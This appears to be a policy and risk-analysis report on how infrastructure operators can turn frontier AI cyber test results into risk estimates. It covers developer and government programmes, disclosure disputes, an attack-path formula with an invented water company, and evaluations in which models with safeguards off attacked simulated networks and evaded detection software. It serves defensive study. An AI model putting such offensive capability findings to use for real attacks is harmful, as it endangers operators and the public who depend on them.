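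Gold Eagle has launched, but it is unclear whether it is working. In August, experts called the government's promises overblown but thought Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to patch first, according to *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (Geller, 2026). There is little public evidence of what it has delivered to operators since then. Help with priorities would be valuable in itself, because if models find flaws faster than a plant can install updates, the plant needs to know which few updates it can't postpone.

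Shortages of money and staff may limit what reaches smaller operators. According to the Congressional Research Service, the order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury did not specifically request funding for the clearinghouse for the 2027 financial year. The order also directs CISA to make security tools, including covered models where appropriate, more accessible to operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. But Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) reported in April that the administration had already cut CISA's funding and staff and proposed further cuts. By November, CISA was also absent from public discussions of the White House's new AI task force. Experts said its absence could make it harder for the task force to work with infrastructure operators, according to Geller's *As the White House touts its AI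 task force* (2026).

Operators also get some information less formally. Earlier in 2026, when developers seemed close to releasing models that could help both attackers and defenders, officials encouraged utility executives to talk to them about the consequences for the energy sector. Michael Coe of the American Public Power Association, which represents local utilities, described these contacts to S&P Global and said that the industry and government would need to develop and apply fixes as quickly as the models found flaws. The association also runs a federally funded programme that assesses local utilities' office and plant systems.

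### What developers provide

Developers' own programmes offer operators tools and help, but apparently not confidential test results. The best-known programme is Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to its Claude Mythos models in spring 2026. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes the recipients as organisations that secure the most critical software. They use the models to look for vulnerabilities and must then confirm and repair what they find.

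The first partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing were mostly large technology and finance companies. Suppliers of operational technology and their industry groups pressed for access and argued that the rollout had left out a widely exposed part of critical infrastructure that hackers often target, according to Nextgov's *Operational technology providers are feeling ‘annoyance’ at exclusion from Anthropic’s Mythos rollout* (2026). In June Anthropic extended the project to 150 organisations across 15 countries, with power and water among the target sectors, according to AInauten's *Anthropic scales Claude Mythos to critical infrastructure in 15 countries*. ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* puts the total at more than 200 and lists the bank JPMorganChase among them.

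Dragos, which specialises in protecting plant systems (operational technology, or OT), is one of the later partners. According to its announcement, most AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities have been developed and tested on IT. Dragos will contribute its findings to Anthropic's combined reporting on the programme and share what it learns about AI and OT security with other practitioners. An operator that isn't a partner may therefore learn the general lessons but not necessarily every flaw found.

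Project Glasswing found flaws more easily than it removed them. In October, Anthropic (2026) said that partners had uncovered many vulnerabilities, "but we haven’t yet achieved a sufficient reduction in cyber risk." At the same time, it announced the Anthropic Cyber Mission, which includes a Critical Infrastructure Defense Program that provides frontier models, on-site engineers and threat research to help defend operational technology.

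Most of this help goes to the companies that protect or supply operators. Participating companies use it to find and fix weaknesses in their customers' systems, according to *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026). The eleven founding partners include security specialists such as Dragos and Nozomi Networks, consultancies such as Deloitte and PwC, and the equipment makers Hitachi and Rockwell Automation. This mix matters to a small operator because a repair to a Rockwell controller can benefit every owner who installs the update, while a consultancy's scan of a client's network benefits only that client.

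Sabin reports that Anthropic did not say who would pay for the programme's computing or whether partners would get free access, and that it was unclear how they would test fixes without disrupting utilities. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* that Hitachi is to join working groups and share its knowledge of plant systems. That might help with safe testing. Anthropic is starting with a small group of providers to learn what works, and concedes that infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix".

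Anthropic has also given models and technical support to more than half of US states and to some large infrastructure operators. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, lists the uses as scanning and patching code, responding to incidents, and red teaming (attacking one's own systems to find weaknesses). These are the clearest cases of an operator receiving help directly from the developer.

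Security professionals can apply for access without joining either programme. Anthropic's public models block most cyber work because attackers can use the same skills as defenders to find flaws. Its expanded Cyber Verification Program relaxes these blocks for vetted applicants at three levels of access. This might be enough for a company with a good security team, but a company without one would struggle to use the access and might also struggle to qualify.

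Another Anthropic service, OSS Scanner, gives up some accuracy for speed. It searches open-source code, the freely shared software on which many commercial products depend, and sends reports straight to the people who maintain it. Each report contains an explanation of the flaw, a demonstration of it and a suggested repair, but no human checks the report before it is sent. According to Johnson, some organisations had asked for everything the model found, including unreviewed findings. An operator benefits only when a maintainer accepts a repair and a supplier includes it in a product.

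OpenAI has a comparable programme that reaches small operators more directly. In September it committed $1 billion in subsidised model access, training, technical support and partnerships, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026). It will offer its models to local governments, water systems, electricity providers and regional banks under the name Daybreak for America. It is also working with more than 35 technology and security services to build the models into products that operators may already use. A pilot with the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center will train security staff in state and local government. A small private water company could use the models, but the pilot's training might not be open to it.

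A company can learn more from access to a model than from the model's test report. A partner that runs Mythos on its own software finds out which of its flaws the model can detect, whereas AISI's results come from networks that AISI built. The partner can use these findings to assess its vulnerability, a part of the risk assessment for which a published test provides little information.

### What a large bank and a small water utility would learn

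The table compares a large US bank that belongs to a developer's programme with a small private water utility that doesn't.

| Channel | Large bank | Small water utility |
|---|---|---|
| Published results and advice | The scores and conditions of the test, which its own specialists can compare with its defences | The same documents, of which the official advice is probably the most useful |
| US government | Warnings about flaws, and perhaps a new model before general release | Warnings about flaws if the clearinghouse reaches it, and tools if CISA can provide them |
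| Developers | Flaws that a restricted model finds in the bank's own software | Repairs from its suppliers, and perhaps subsidised access to a model |

Both companies can read the NCSC's post, even though the NCSC wrote it for the UK, but neither has a right to see the results of the classified benchmark. They differ most in what they can learn about their own systems. The bank can run a powerful model on its own code, possibly months before criminals have anything similar, while the utility learns that attackers are becoming more capable and has to work out for itself whether its equipment is exposed.

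The bank also has closer contact with government. The Treasury leads the clearinghouse, and several federal agencies supervise banks. Bracken (2026) reports in *Financial regulators defend cyber practices as AI attacks escalate* that four of these agencies told a congressional committee on 1 December that they were being "vigilant" about cyber threats. A bank therefore has officials to ask about test findings, and staff whose job includes asking them, though this doesn't mean that the agencies pass findings on.

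A utility may get most of its protection without learning much about AI. For example, KBY Technologies sets out the NCSC's questions about internet-facing systems: whether the organisation knows what it has exposed, whether it maintains those systems quickly enough, whether it could detect suspicious activity, and whether it could isolate a system and recover it. A utility can answer these without knowing how any AI model scored on a test. If it finds a pump controller connected to the internet for no good reason, it can disconnect the controller right away.

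The harder problem is what to do when the answer to one of those questions is no. Anthropic refers to "severe resource shortages" among the people who defend infrastructure. A fuller test report would not give a utility more staff, and a free model would not help if nobody there had time to use it. Help through an equipment maker or a security contractor requires less work from the utility, so it is probably the more promising route for small operators. But the utility needs a supplier that takes part, and somebody has to pay for the work.

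### The dispute over disclosure

Testers and developers have good reasons to keep some findings to themselves. If a model discovers an unpatched flaw in a particular controller, publishing the method would help attackers immediately. The usual compromise in software security is to tell the manufacturer first and publish after a patch is ready. This works less well for plant systems, where known flaws can stay open for years, as Constantin notes. Attackers can study a patch to work out what it repairs, then use the flaw against plants still waiting for a maintenance shutdown.

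The same concern is a reason to restrict the models themselves. Defenders need time to use a new tool before attackers get a similar one, and they may need more time than attackers do. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that Dave Chismon, a senior official at the NCSC, has argued that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. On this view, releasing everything to everyone at once would favour attackers.

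One argument for wider disclosure is that restricted programmes leave some operators out. The OT suppliers who complained in May asked only to be included among the trusted partners, not for the findings to be published. But any list of partners will exclude some companies, and small ones are likely to be among them. They also can't count on the restriction lasting. A guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, argued that Mythos belonged to a class of capability that would probably spread, pointing to OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Cyber and a system from the Chinese company 360 Digital Security Group. If that is right, restricting one model only delays attackers, and operators outside the programme may not know during that time what to prepare for.

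Much therefore depends on whether partners use the delay to protect other companies. If they repair widely used products, a water utility can benefit even if it has never heard of the programme. Some evidence suggests this is happening. Martin reports that software makers issued patches at record rates after a June warning from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, and that by September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks. That fits the case for restricted access, but attackers may simply have been slow to adopt the new tools. Patches also protect only those who install them, so a utility that can't keep up faces a growing list of known vulnerabilities.

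Secrecy also creates a security risk because it concentrates valuable information in a few places. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that collecting sensitive model details and threat data in federal systems could make those systems a target. A list of confirmed, unrepaired flaws would be very useful to an attacker. The hearing that Bracken covered followed a breach of a system at the Treasury, the department in charge of setting up Gold Eagle, though that breach doesn't show that Gold Eagle's data is unsafe.

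The two sides often seem to be arguing about different information. A flaw in a real product endangers everyone who owns it, so there is a strong case for keeping it secret until they can protect themselves. A test range belongs to a fictional company, so AISI could publish the mistake in Zero Energy's router, the protections it had switched off and the cost of each attack without exposing anyone's network. Zorz reports that the Astra models devised new techniques to get through Zero Energy. Some of those might work on real systems, which makes it harder to decide what to publish. Testers could describe such a technique in general terms and withhold the working code.

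The US benchmark could allow a similar division. The government has good reason to keep the test tasks secret, because developers could otherwise train their models on them, deliberately or not. It has less reason to withhold a list of which common defences stopped a model and which did not. A small utility could check its own network against that list, and an attacker would learn little from it except which targets to avoid.

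## Turning a test result into an operator's risk estimate

A test result matters to an operator's risk assessment when it contradicts something the assessment relies on. Suppose a water company wrote in its 2025 assessment that taking over its office network would need a skilled team and several weeks, so few criminals would try. AISI's Zero Energy test, which GPT-6.2 Astra solved in hours, is evidence against that assumption. The test doesn't address whether staff could run the treatment works by hand if the control screens failed, which the same assessment also assumes.

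Operators who follow the standard guides to security risk must still work out how large the correction should be. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* (2026) lists ISO/IEC 27005, NIST SP 800-30, OCTAVE and CORAS among the established guides. They set out a process for identifying, analysing and treating risks, but no single method for estimating how often losses will occur. Operators can use the following five steps with any of them.

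### From finding to decision

1. Restate the finding with its test conditions. "AI can now hack hardened networks" is too vague to use. A usable version says that in November 2026 a pre-release GPT-6.2 Astra, with its cyber safeguards off, gained administrative control of part of one simulated company network in 12 of 12 attempts. It started with a connection but no login, and nobody was watching the network.

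2. Name the assumption that the finding touches. This is usually an assumption about attackers, such as how skilled they must be or how long they would take. It can also concern the operator. Thapa and colleagues list several old assumptions about infrastructure that AI calls into question, including separated networks, stable procedures and decisions made at human speed. A plan that gives the duty engineer an hour to answer an alarm relies on the last of these. If the finding touches no assumption, the operator can file it and stop.

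3. Compare the test conditions with the operator's own. According to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), models that carried out multistep attacks on ranges had explicit instructions and network access, and faced no active defences. A real attacker can easily supply the instructions. Access may take one successful fraudulent email. Whether the attacker also meets no defence depends on who is watching the operator's network at three in the morning. The operator should note whether each difference makes its own network easier or harder to attack than the test network.

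4. Revise that one estimate, as a range. The range has to allow for the small number of test attempts and for the differences found in step 3, which usually matter more. The other estimates stay as they were until there is evidence about them too.

5. Decide on a control, an owner and a review date. Accepting the risk is a legitimate decision if a named person makes it. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, report on a workshop of 22 experts who generally agreed that new evidence should trigger updates, and not the calendar alone. Their examples include a much more capable model, a new kind of attack and the failure of a core assumption. The operator should therefore list the events that would bring its review forward.

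### The attack-path formula

Step 4 needs an estimate that a test can actually inform. "The chance that an attack succeeds" is too broad for an attack that begins in an office inbox and ends at a chemical dosing pump, because a test of office networks covers only part of the route. Splitting the route at its main barriers gives:

yearly frequency of serious harm = rate of initial break-ins × chance of taking over the business network × chance of crossing to the control network × chance of causing a physical effect × chance that manual fallback fails

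The first term is a number of events per year and can exceed one. The other four are probabilities, and each applies only to attackers who have passed the earlier barriers. The result resembles "loss event frequency" in Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a widely used method for quantifying cyber risk. *A Framework to Quantify the Probability of Future Cyber Loss Events* defines this as the estimated rate at which a particular threat scenario leads to a loss. FAIR combines this frequency with the cost of each event.

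The formula covers only the route through the business network. An attacker who finds a pump controller exposed to the internet skips that network, so this second route needs its own calculation. The operator then adds the two frequencies.

### An invented water company

The following company is illustrative. Its figures are made up to show the arithmetic, and no operator should borrow them.

| Term | Starting value | Possible sources of better evidence |
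|---|---|---|
| Initial break-ins per year | 0.5 | The company's incident records and those of similar companies |
| Chance of taking over the business network | 0.1 | General model tests, and hired testers who attack the office network |
| Chance of crossing to the control network | 0.2 | A survey of the links between the networks, and hired testers |
| Chance of causing a physical effect | 0.1 | Tests on the sector's equipment, and the plant's own engineers |
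| Chance that manual fallback fails | 0.3 | Drills in which staff run the works by hand |

Multiplying the starting values gives 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0003 a year, or about once in 3,300 years.

The company then reads a general test result like the one from Zero Energy, which is relevant to the second term, the chance that an attacker takes over the business network. Unlike the test range, the company has someone watching its network during office hours, but it patches slowly and owns some forgotten old servers. It estimates that a capable attacker with a current model would take over the network 20% to 70% of the time, and uses 0.5 as its working value. This raises the frequency to 0.0015, with low and high estimates of 0.0006 and 0.0021.

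Later, a sector test shows that a model can manipulate treatment controllers like the company's. The company raises the fourth term from 0.1 to 0.5, which increases the frequency to 0.0075. The general test could not have justified this change because its network contained no plant equipment.

The company responds by separating its networks more fully. It removes a permanent remote connection that a supplier no longer needs and routes the remaining traffic through a single monitored gateway. If this cuts the third term from 0.2 to 0.04, the frequency returns to 0.0015. The 0.04 is only a target until hired testers have tried to cross from one network to the other.

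| Situation | Frequency per year | Chance of at least one event in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.0003 | 0.3% |
| After the general test | 0.0015 | 1.5% |
| After the sector test as well | 0.0075 | 7% |
| After better separation | 0.0015 | 1.5% |

The company could work out that the general finding multiplied its risk by five without knowing any of the other terms, but it needed those terms to judge whether the new risk was large. Two companies could make the same change to the second term and still have very different third terms. If one has a flat network, where anyone who controls the office computers can reach the plant, its third term is 1. If the other has almost complete separation, its third term might be 0.01. With the original company's other starting values, their frequencies after the general test are 0.0075 and 0.000075. Risk has risen fivefold at both companies,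 but it is a hundred times higher at the first than at the second. A company cannot learn from any test of an AI model which of the two it resembles.

The company can also compensate for the weakened barrier by reducing any other term in the calculation. Cutting any term to a fifth has the same effect on the product, so the company can look for the cheapest cut. Better separation might cost less than hardening every office computer, and regular practice at running the works by hand might cost less than either.

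The externality that DSIT described reappears when the risk is expressed in money. Suppose a serious event would cost the company £20 million, but would cost society as a whole, including the company and its customers, £200 million. If better separation prevents an average of 0.006 events a year, it saves the company £120,000 a year and society £1.2 million. A project to achieve this at £500,000 a year would therefore cost the company more than it saved, even though it would be worthwhile for society.

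### When one attacker is good at everything

Multiplying the terms is sound if each one describes the attackers who got past the earlier barriers. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that the product then follows from the chain rule of probability, which doesn't require the steps to be independent. People tend to estimate each term for attackers in general, but an attacker who has already taken over the business network is probably more capable than average, and so more likely to get through the next barrier.

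The size of the error can be surprising. Suppose the water company's break-ins come from two kinds of attacker:

| Attacker | Share of break-ins | Takes over business network | Crosses to control network | Causes physical effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Capable | 10% | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Average | | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The averages equal the company's starting values, and their product is 0.002. Calculating the chance of completing the whole route for each kind of attacker and then averaging gives 0.02, ten times as much. With 0.5 break-ins a year and a 0.3 chance that fallback fails, the true frequency is 0.003 a year, compared with the company's estimate of 0.0003. The capable tenth of attackers causes 98% of the harm. The formula should have used 0.1, 0.425 and 0.47, because most of the attackers who reach the later barriers are capable ones.

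AI can make this worse by turning ordinary attackers into capable ones. If the capable share rises from 10% to 30%, the average chance of taking over the business network doubles, from 0.1 to 0.2. The company's overall risk roughly triples, because the newly capable attackers also get better at the other two steps. A company that revised only the chance of taking over the business network would conclude that its risk had doubled.

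Jackson and colleagues note that five terms have ten pairs that could be correlated, and ten terms have 45. Most current models of AI risk treat the terms as independent, an assumption Jackson and colleagues call "rarely justified". They expect AI capabilities to improve together, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably good at evading detection too. Irregular's results for GPT-6 Astra are a partial exception, since the model beat its predecessor at attacking networks but hardly improved at avoiding detection. An operator therefore shouldn't assume that a new model leaves the other terms unchanged, or that it raises all of them equally.

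The simplest remedy is to calculate the route separately for two or three kinds of attacker and add the results. This can change which control looks best. Suppose better separation keeps out every ordinary attacker but still lets capable ones through 40% of the time. The average chance of crossing falls by 80%, from 0.2 to 0.04, as the company hoped. But total risk falls by only about 40%, because the better separation mainly stopped attackers who were unlikely to get much further anyway.

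Controls that work regardless of the attacker's skill do better in this calculation. A dosing pump that is physically too small to deliver a dangerous dose stops both kinds of attacker. Manual operation is less certain to work, because a capable attacker might also lock staff out of the phone system or the instructions they need.

### Published methods

Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) made the most detailed published attempt to estimate cyber risk from AI test scores in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They choose an attack scenario, model it, and estimate the yearly damage if attackers had no useful AI. They then pick benchmarks as indicators of AI ability, ask experts how each level of ability would change the estimates, and combine the answers by simulation. For each scenario, they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes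 in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. They calculate the chance of success by multiplying the probabilities of the attack's steps, which experts estimate assuming the previous step succeeded.

The method resembles the attack-path formula, but it estimates yearly damage across all victims of a type of attack, whereas the water company wants to know how often one plant will suffer. It is also laborious. For a single scenario, each expert had to provide 50 estimates with reasons and uncertainty ranges, which took weeks or months. Nine of the 43 specialists approached took part.

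Two of the nine scenarios involve an attacker who moves from office systems to plant controls. In one, a state-backed group gets into a regional electricity distributor with about 500,000 customers, crosses into its operational network and opens circuit breakers. These two scenarios ought to be the most useful for infrastructure, but they have the weakest evidence. The human experts assessed AI's effect on only one scenario, ransomware against a small company. For the rest, the researchers prompted a language model to play five specialists, and one human expert checked the results for implausible values.

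In the ransomware scenario, the simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human experts' on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The increase in total risk calculated from the human estimates was in some cases more than ten times the increase calculated from the simulated ones. Murray and colleagues recommend using their results only for relative and directional comparisons, such as deciding which risks to tackle first. They also left out any response by defenders, so an operator that is improving its defences would have to add the effect of those improvements.

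An earlier pilot is closer to what a single operator could do. In *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation*, Murray, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) asked specialists to revise one term, the chance that a criminal group succeeds in creating and deploying malware, from a starting value of 25%. The experts estimated how that chance would change if an AI model could solve each of a series of increasingly difficult hacking puzzles. They put it at 30–35% with the models of early 2025, and 40–65% with a model that could solve the hardest puzzles. Only seven people answered every question, the researchers excluded two experts who had misread the question, and the rest disagreed widely. The estimates are therefore rough, but they are given as ranges, and the method shows which term changed and why.

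The pilot used a procedure called IDEA, for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate". Participants study the evidence and write down their own estimates, compare and discuss them, then revise them privately. The organisers combine the final answers mathematically, so participants don't have to agree. A water company could do this in an afternoon with a security manager, a control engineer and a shift supervisor. Having each person write their first estimate alone stops the most senior person from setting everyone else's answer.

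Using a range score directly as a probability is quicker but riskier. Anterola and colleagues treat Mythos Preview's 6 completions in 10 attempts at The Last Ones as a 0.60 chance of taking over a large company's network. They also multiply estimates for the separate phases of such an attack and get 0.084, about a seventh as much. They do not resolve the difference. Part of it arises because the product includes a 0.6 chance of breaking in, whereas the model started the range with a foothold. Removing that phase raises the product to 0.14, still less than a quarter of 0.60. The lack of defenses on the range and the use of phase estimates from a different kind of attack could each explain some of the remaining gap.

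For disrupting critical infrastructure, the same paper uses a success rate of 0.002 for the additional attempts that AI makes possible. This reflects the researchers' judgement that AI would draw less skilled people into attacks that mostly fail, and that a model at Mythos Preview's level would add little to operations that need rare access and long-term stealth. That judgement may have been reasonable, but no test produced the figure. A water company that used the paper's 0.60 instead would be relying on a test of office networks.

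*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson et al., 2026) applies a more flexible method, the Bayesian network, to decisions about how much AI-enabled cyber risk is too much. A Bayesian network is a diagram of linked variables in which the probability of each variable depends on those that feed into it. "Capable attacker" could feed into all three barriers at the water company, which would correct the averaging error automatically. According to the paper, such a network can also include defences and update its estimates as evidence arrives. But the number of probabilities to fill in can grow exponentially with the number of links, and a standard network can't represent a back-and-forth between attacker and defender. A large electricity company with a risk team might find this worthwhile. For a small utility, a spreadsheet with one row for each of the two kinds of attacker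 would give much of the same benefit.

### Operators without the data

Many operators have too little data for any of these methods, and even the companies that build frontier models mostly avoid them. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) says risk thresholds directly measure the right thing but are hard to apply reliably. The Forum's members mostly use capability thresholds, written in words, and support them with threat models that state the attacker, the route, the steps and the assumptions behind each.

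An operator can do the same with the attack path by describing each barrier in words and rating it as weak, moderate or strong. A test finding might lower the business network's rating from strong to weak. The operator then asks which of the remaining barriers it trusts, and on what evidence. If the only strong barrier left is manual fallback, and staff last practised it four years ago, the operator can see without multiplying probabilities that the next step is to practise it again.

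Rating the barriers separately is important because a single rating for the whole scenario can hide a large increase in risk. Many risk registers use a single rating, and the lowest band often covers anything rarer than once in a hundred years. The water company's results, from 0.0003 to 0.0075, all fall into that band, so a 25-fold increase would leave the register unchanged and the board would not learn of it from the register.

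Thapa and colleagues offer a set of questions for infrastructure that is broader than the attack path, under five headings: new abilities for attackers and defenders, ways in through data and suppliers, spread between connected systems, who is really in control when something goes wrong, and whether the organisation can respond. Model tests mostly address the first. Asking about spread could reveal a problem that the formula misses completely, such as a water company and its electricity supplier depending on the same remote-access product.

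People can agree on a verbal rating such as "moderate" while meaning very different things by it. The Forum acknowledges this problem in its members' policies, where developers still have to judge what counts as "significant" help to an attacker. An operator can reduce the problem by giving each rating a rough numerical meaning, for instance that a moderate barrier would stop between a third and two-thirds of capable attackers.

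### Are the numbers only guesses?

A sceptical engineer could object that multiplying five guesses just produces a sixth. As far as the absolute frequency goes, this is close to the truth. Suppose that after the sector test the water company writes down how unsure it really is:

- 0.2 to 1 break-ins a year
- 0.2 to 0.7 for taking over the business network
- 0.05 to 0.5 for crossing to the control network
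- 0.2 to 0.8 for causing a physical effect
- 0.1 to 0.6 for fallback failing

Multiplying the low ends gives once in 25,000 years, and multiplying the high ends gives once in six.

Published methods usually deal with this through Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer repeatedly draws a value from each range and multiplies them. High draws for some terms partly cancel low draws for others, so most results fall in a narrower band. If each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value and the errors are unrelated, the company's band runs from very roughly 0.0004 to 0.017. The top of that band is still more than 40 times the bottom. If the company is too optimistic about all of its defences, the errors are in the same direction and don't cancel.

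Adding costs to the risk estimate introduces another weakness. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) uses a bell curve on a logarithmic scale for the loss from each incident, and notes that this curve understates the most extreme losses. Infrastructure is critical because such losses are possible, so a water company should assess its worst credible case separately instead of relying on an average.

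Comparisons are more robust than totals. If the company's estimate of break-ins is three times too high, the error applies both before and after the separation project, so the ratio stays the same. Jackson and colleagues argue that agreement on the order of priorities may matter more than accuracy, since two risk models can give different estimates of yearly damage and still rank the controls the same way. But the order could change if, for example, separation stops only ordinary attackers. The company should therefore repeat the comparison with different assumptions about who is attacking. If the same control ranks first each time, the company can go ahead with it without knowing the true frequency of break-ins. Whether the control is worth its price still depends on that frequency, and more calculation can't settle the sceptic's objection on that point.

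Nobody can check a once-in-670-years estimate against history, but a company can gather evidence on the parts that make it up. Hired testers can try to cross into the control network, and a drill can show whether the night shift can run the works by hand. According to *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard*, an organisation can use its own records to gradually move an estimate from an industry average towards its own experience. For the water company, this would help most with estimating the rate of break-ins and least with estimating physical damage, of which it may have no records.

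A company that does not write down a number is still guessing. If it decides against separating its networks, it has judged that the risk is too small to justify the cost. Murray and colleagues defend publishing uncertain figures because experts can then see exactly where they disagree. The same can happen inside a company. If the security manager puts the chance of crossing to the control network at 0.05 and the control engineer puts it at 0.5, they can discuss why, and may find that one of them knows about a contractor's modem that the other has never heard of. If both had written "medium", they would not have noticed the disagreement.

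The main danger is that readers of a board paper will mistake a rough estimate, such as 0.0075, for a measurement. Jackson and colleagues warn that detailed models built on thin data can give a false sense of accuracy, and that some uses need stronger evidence than others. Rough estimates may be enough to decide which control to fund first, but showing that a risk is below an agreed limit requires cautious, upper-end figures. The water company's 0.0015 could not support such a claim. To avoid misleading its board, the company can mark each term as measured, judged or assumed, and report "very roughly once a century" instead of 0.0075.

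## Findings about attackers that apply in every sector

The invented water company could apply the Zero Energy result to its own office network because the two networks share many features, including Windows machines, administrator accounts and internal services. Banks, hospitals and railways have these too. A finding about a piece of software, a network design or a task an attacker has to carry out applies in a new setting when the same thing is present there and nothing specific to the sector changes the result.

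An operator can check its inventory to see whether it runs the software attacked in a test. It is harder to tell whether its sector changes the test result. A hospital may run the same server software as a bank, but if a scanner's manufacturer forbids an update that the bank has installed, the same attack can fail at the bank and succeed at the hospital.

A test's name is a poor guide to which sectors its results apply to. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists 15 simulated networks, including Financial Capital, Online Retailer and Coffee Roasters. In Financial Capital, the model tampers with a directory of user accounts, moves between machines with valid logins and takes credentials from cloud storage. This should concern a hospital with badly managed accounts as much as a bank. The test doesn't show whether a payment system is safe, because none of the listed steps involves one.

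### Business networks

Findings about ordinary business networks carry over best across sectors. According to OpenAI, AISI built its ranges around weaknesses common in working systems, such as unpatched software, misconfigurations and reused credentials. Real intruders use equally ordinary methods. *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026) reports that 88% of incidents at large organisations began with an attack on an internet-facing application, phishing, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. An insurer and an electricity company are both open to all four. The percentage might differ for small companies.

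A test result is more relevant to an operator whose network resembles the one tested. AISI's judgements of GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview covered only small, weakly defended networks, so they matter more to a rural water company with nobody on duty at night than to a large bank.

One of OpenAI's tests includes automated defences. The model has to find out what the network's detection software looks for and work around it. The software temporarily locks the model out if it sets off too many alarms at once. GPT-5.5 passed, but GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 failed. However, a pass required only one success in 16 attempts, so a model that succeeds in 5% of attempts would pass the test about 56% of the time (1 − 0.95^16).

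### Flaws in shared software

A flaw in a widely used product is present wherever the product is. The operator therefore only has to judge whether it owns the affected version and whether an attacker can reach it, which is less than it has to judge with a network test.

OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on widely used software with strong security, including web browsers, and let it work for days at a time. According to OpenAI, the model found credible memory flaws and sometimes gained partial control over what the software did, but it never produced a complete working attack. It searched widely but was poor at judging which leads deserved more effort. Anthropic's Mythos Preview seems to have got further in finding flaws. A UK official said, according to The Record, that it found thousands of previously unknown flaws, some of which experts and automated tools had missed for more than two decades.

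Patch counts partly support the test results. Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, said in November that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had patched more than a thousand in a month. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) also reports that experts had still not seen a matching rise in attacks that use such flaws. The patch counts include flaws that people found without AI, so they show that discovery has sped up but not how much of the increase is due to AI.

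The UK government has also tried frontier models on its own live systems. Its Project DROMOS began as a four-week pilot. Martin reports that after the government expanded it, the project found "hundreds of potential security issues", some of them critical. Someone still has to check each one, but the project is useful evidence that models can find problems in networks that were not built as tests.

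The immediate result for operators in every sector is more updates to install. ThaiCERT's *National Cyber Security Centre warns that AI is accelerating vulnerability discovery* (2026) reports that in May the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, warned of a "patch wave", a surge of security updates. Digital Watch's *UK’s NCSC chief warns frontier AI will speed up cybersecurity threats* reports that Horne has argued the longer-term effect could be good if suppliers use the same tools on their products.

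### Cheaper attacks by less skilled people

Irregular tested GPT-5.5 on 11 long hacking tasks. OpenAI reports that the average success rate was 26%, up from 9% for GPT-5.4, and that the cost per success fell by a factor of 2.7. The success rate rose by a factor of about 2.9, so each attempt probably cost about as much as before, and the saving came from fewer failures. This inference is rough because both figures are averages over different tasks.

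This finding applies in every sector because the model costs the same whichever one the attacker chooses. But the reward varies, and a fall in cost matters most to operators that were not quite worth attacking before. Suppose, with invented figures, that each successful attack on a small utility costs a criminal group £50,000 and brings in £20,000 in ransom, so the group leaves small utilities alone. If the cost falls by a factor of 2.7, to about £18,500, they become profitable targets, although nothing about them has changed. The fall matters less to a large bank, which was already worth attacking at the higher cost.

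In practice the cost would fall by less, because Irregular counted only the charge for using the model, and criminals also pay for servers, people and moving the money. The arithmetic also doesn't apply to governments, which may attack for reasons other than profit. Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months* reports that Horne has traced three-quarters of the past year's cyberattacks on UK critical infrastructure to hostile states.

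The evidence on attacker skill is less clear. Irregular judged that GPT-5.5 gives significant help to novices and moderately skilled attackers, and sometimes supplies niche knowledge that most experts lack. CAISI's specialists found only a marginal improvement over GPT-5.3-Codex. These judgements are compatible because a model can help a novice a great deal and still be only slightly better than its predecessor. Irregular's judgement is more relevant to an operator whose risk assessment predates both models, because it concerns the total help available. Irregular also thought that weak operational security, meaning a poor ability to avoid detection, would limit the model's use in real attacks.

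These abilities also spread sooner than at least one developer expected. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it estimated that another company would take six to 18 months to release a model with similar hacking skills. GPT-5.5 had roughly matched it by early May. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) pointed out that this made it unclear how much time infrastructure operators had left to prepare.

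### Safeguards against determined users

A developer's safeguards could reduce the risk from a model's abilities by keeping attackers from using them. These safeguards are part of the AI product, not the target's own defenses, so their failure affects every sector an attacker might choose.

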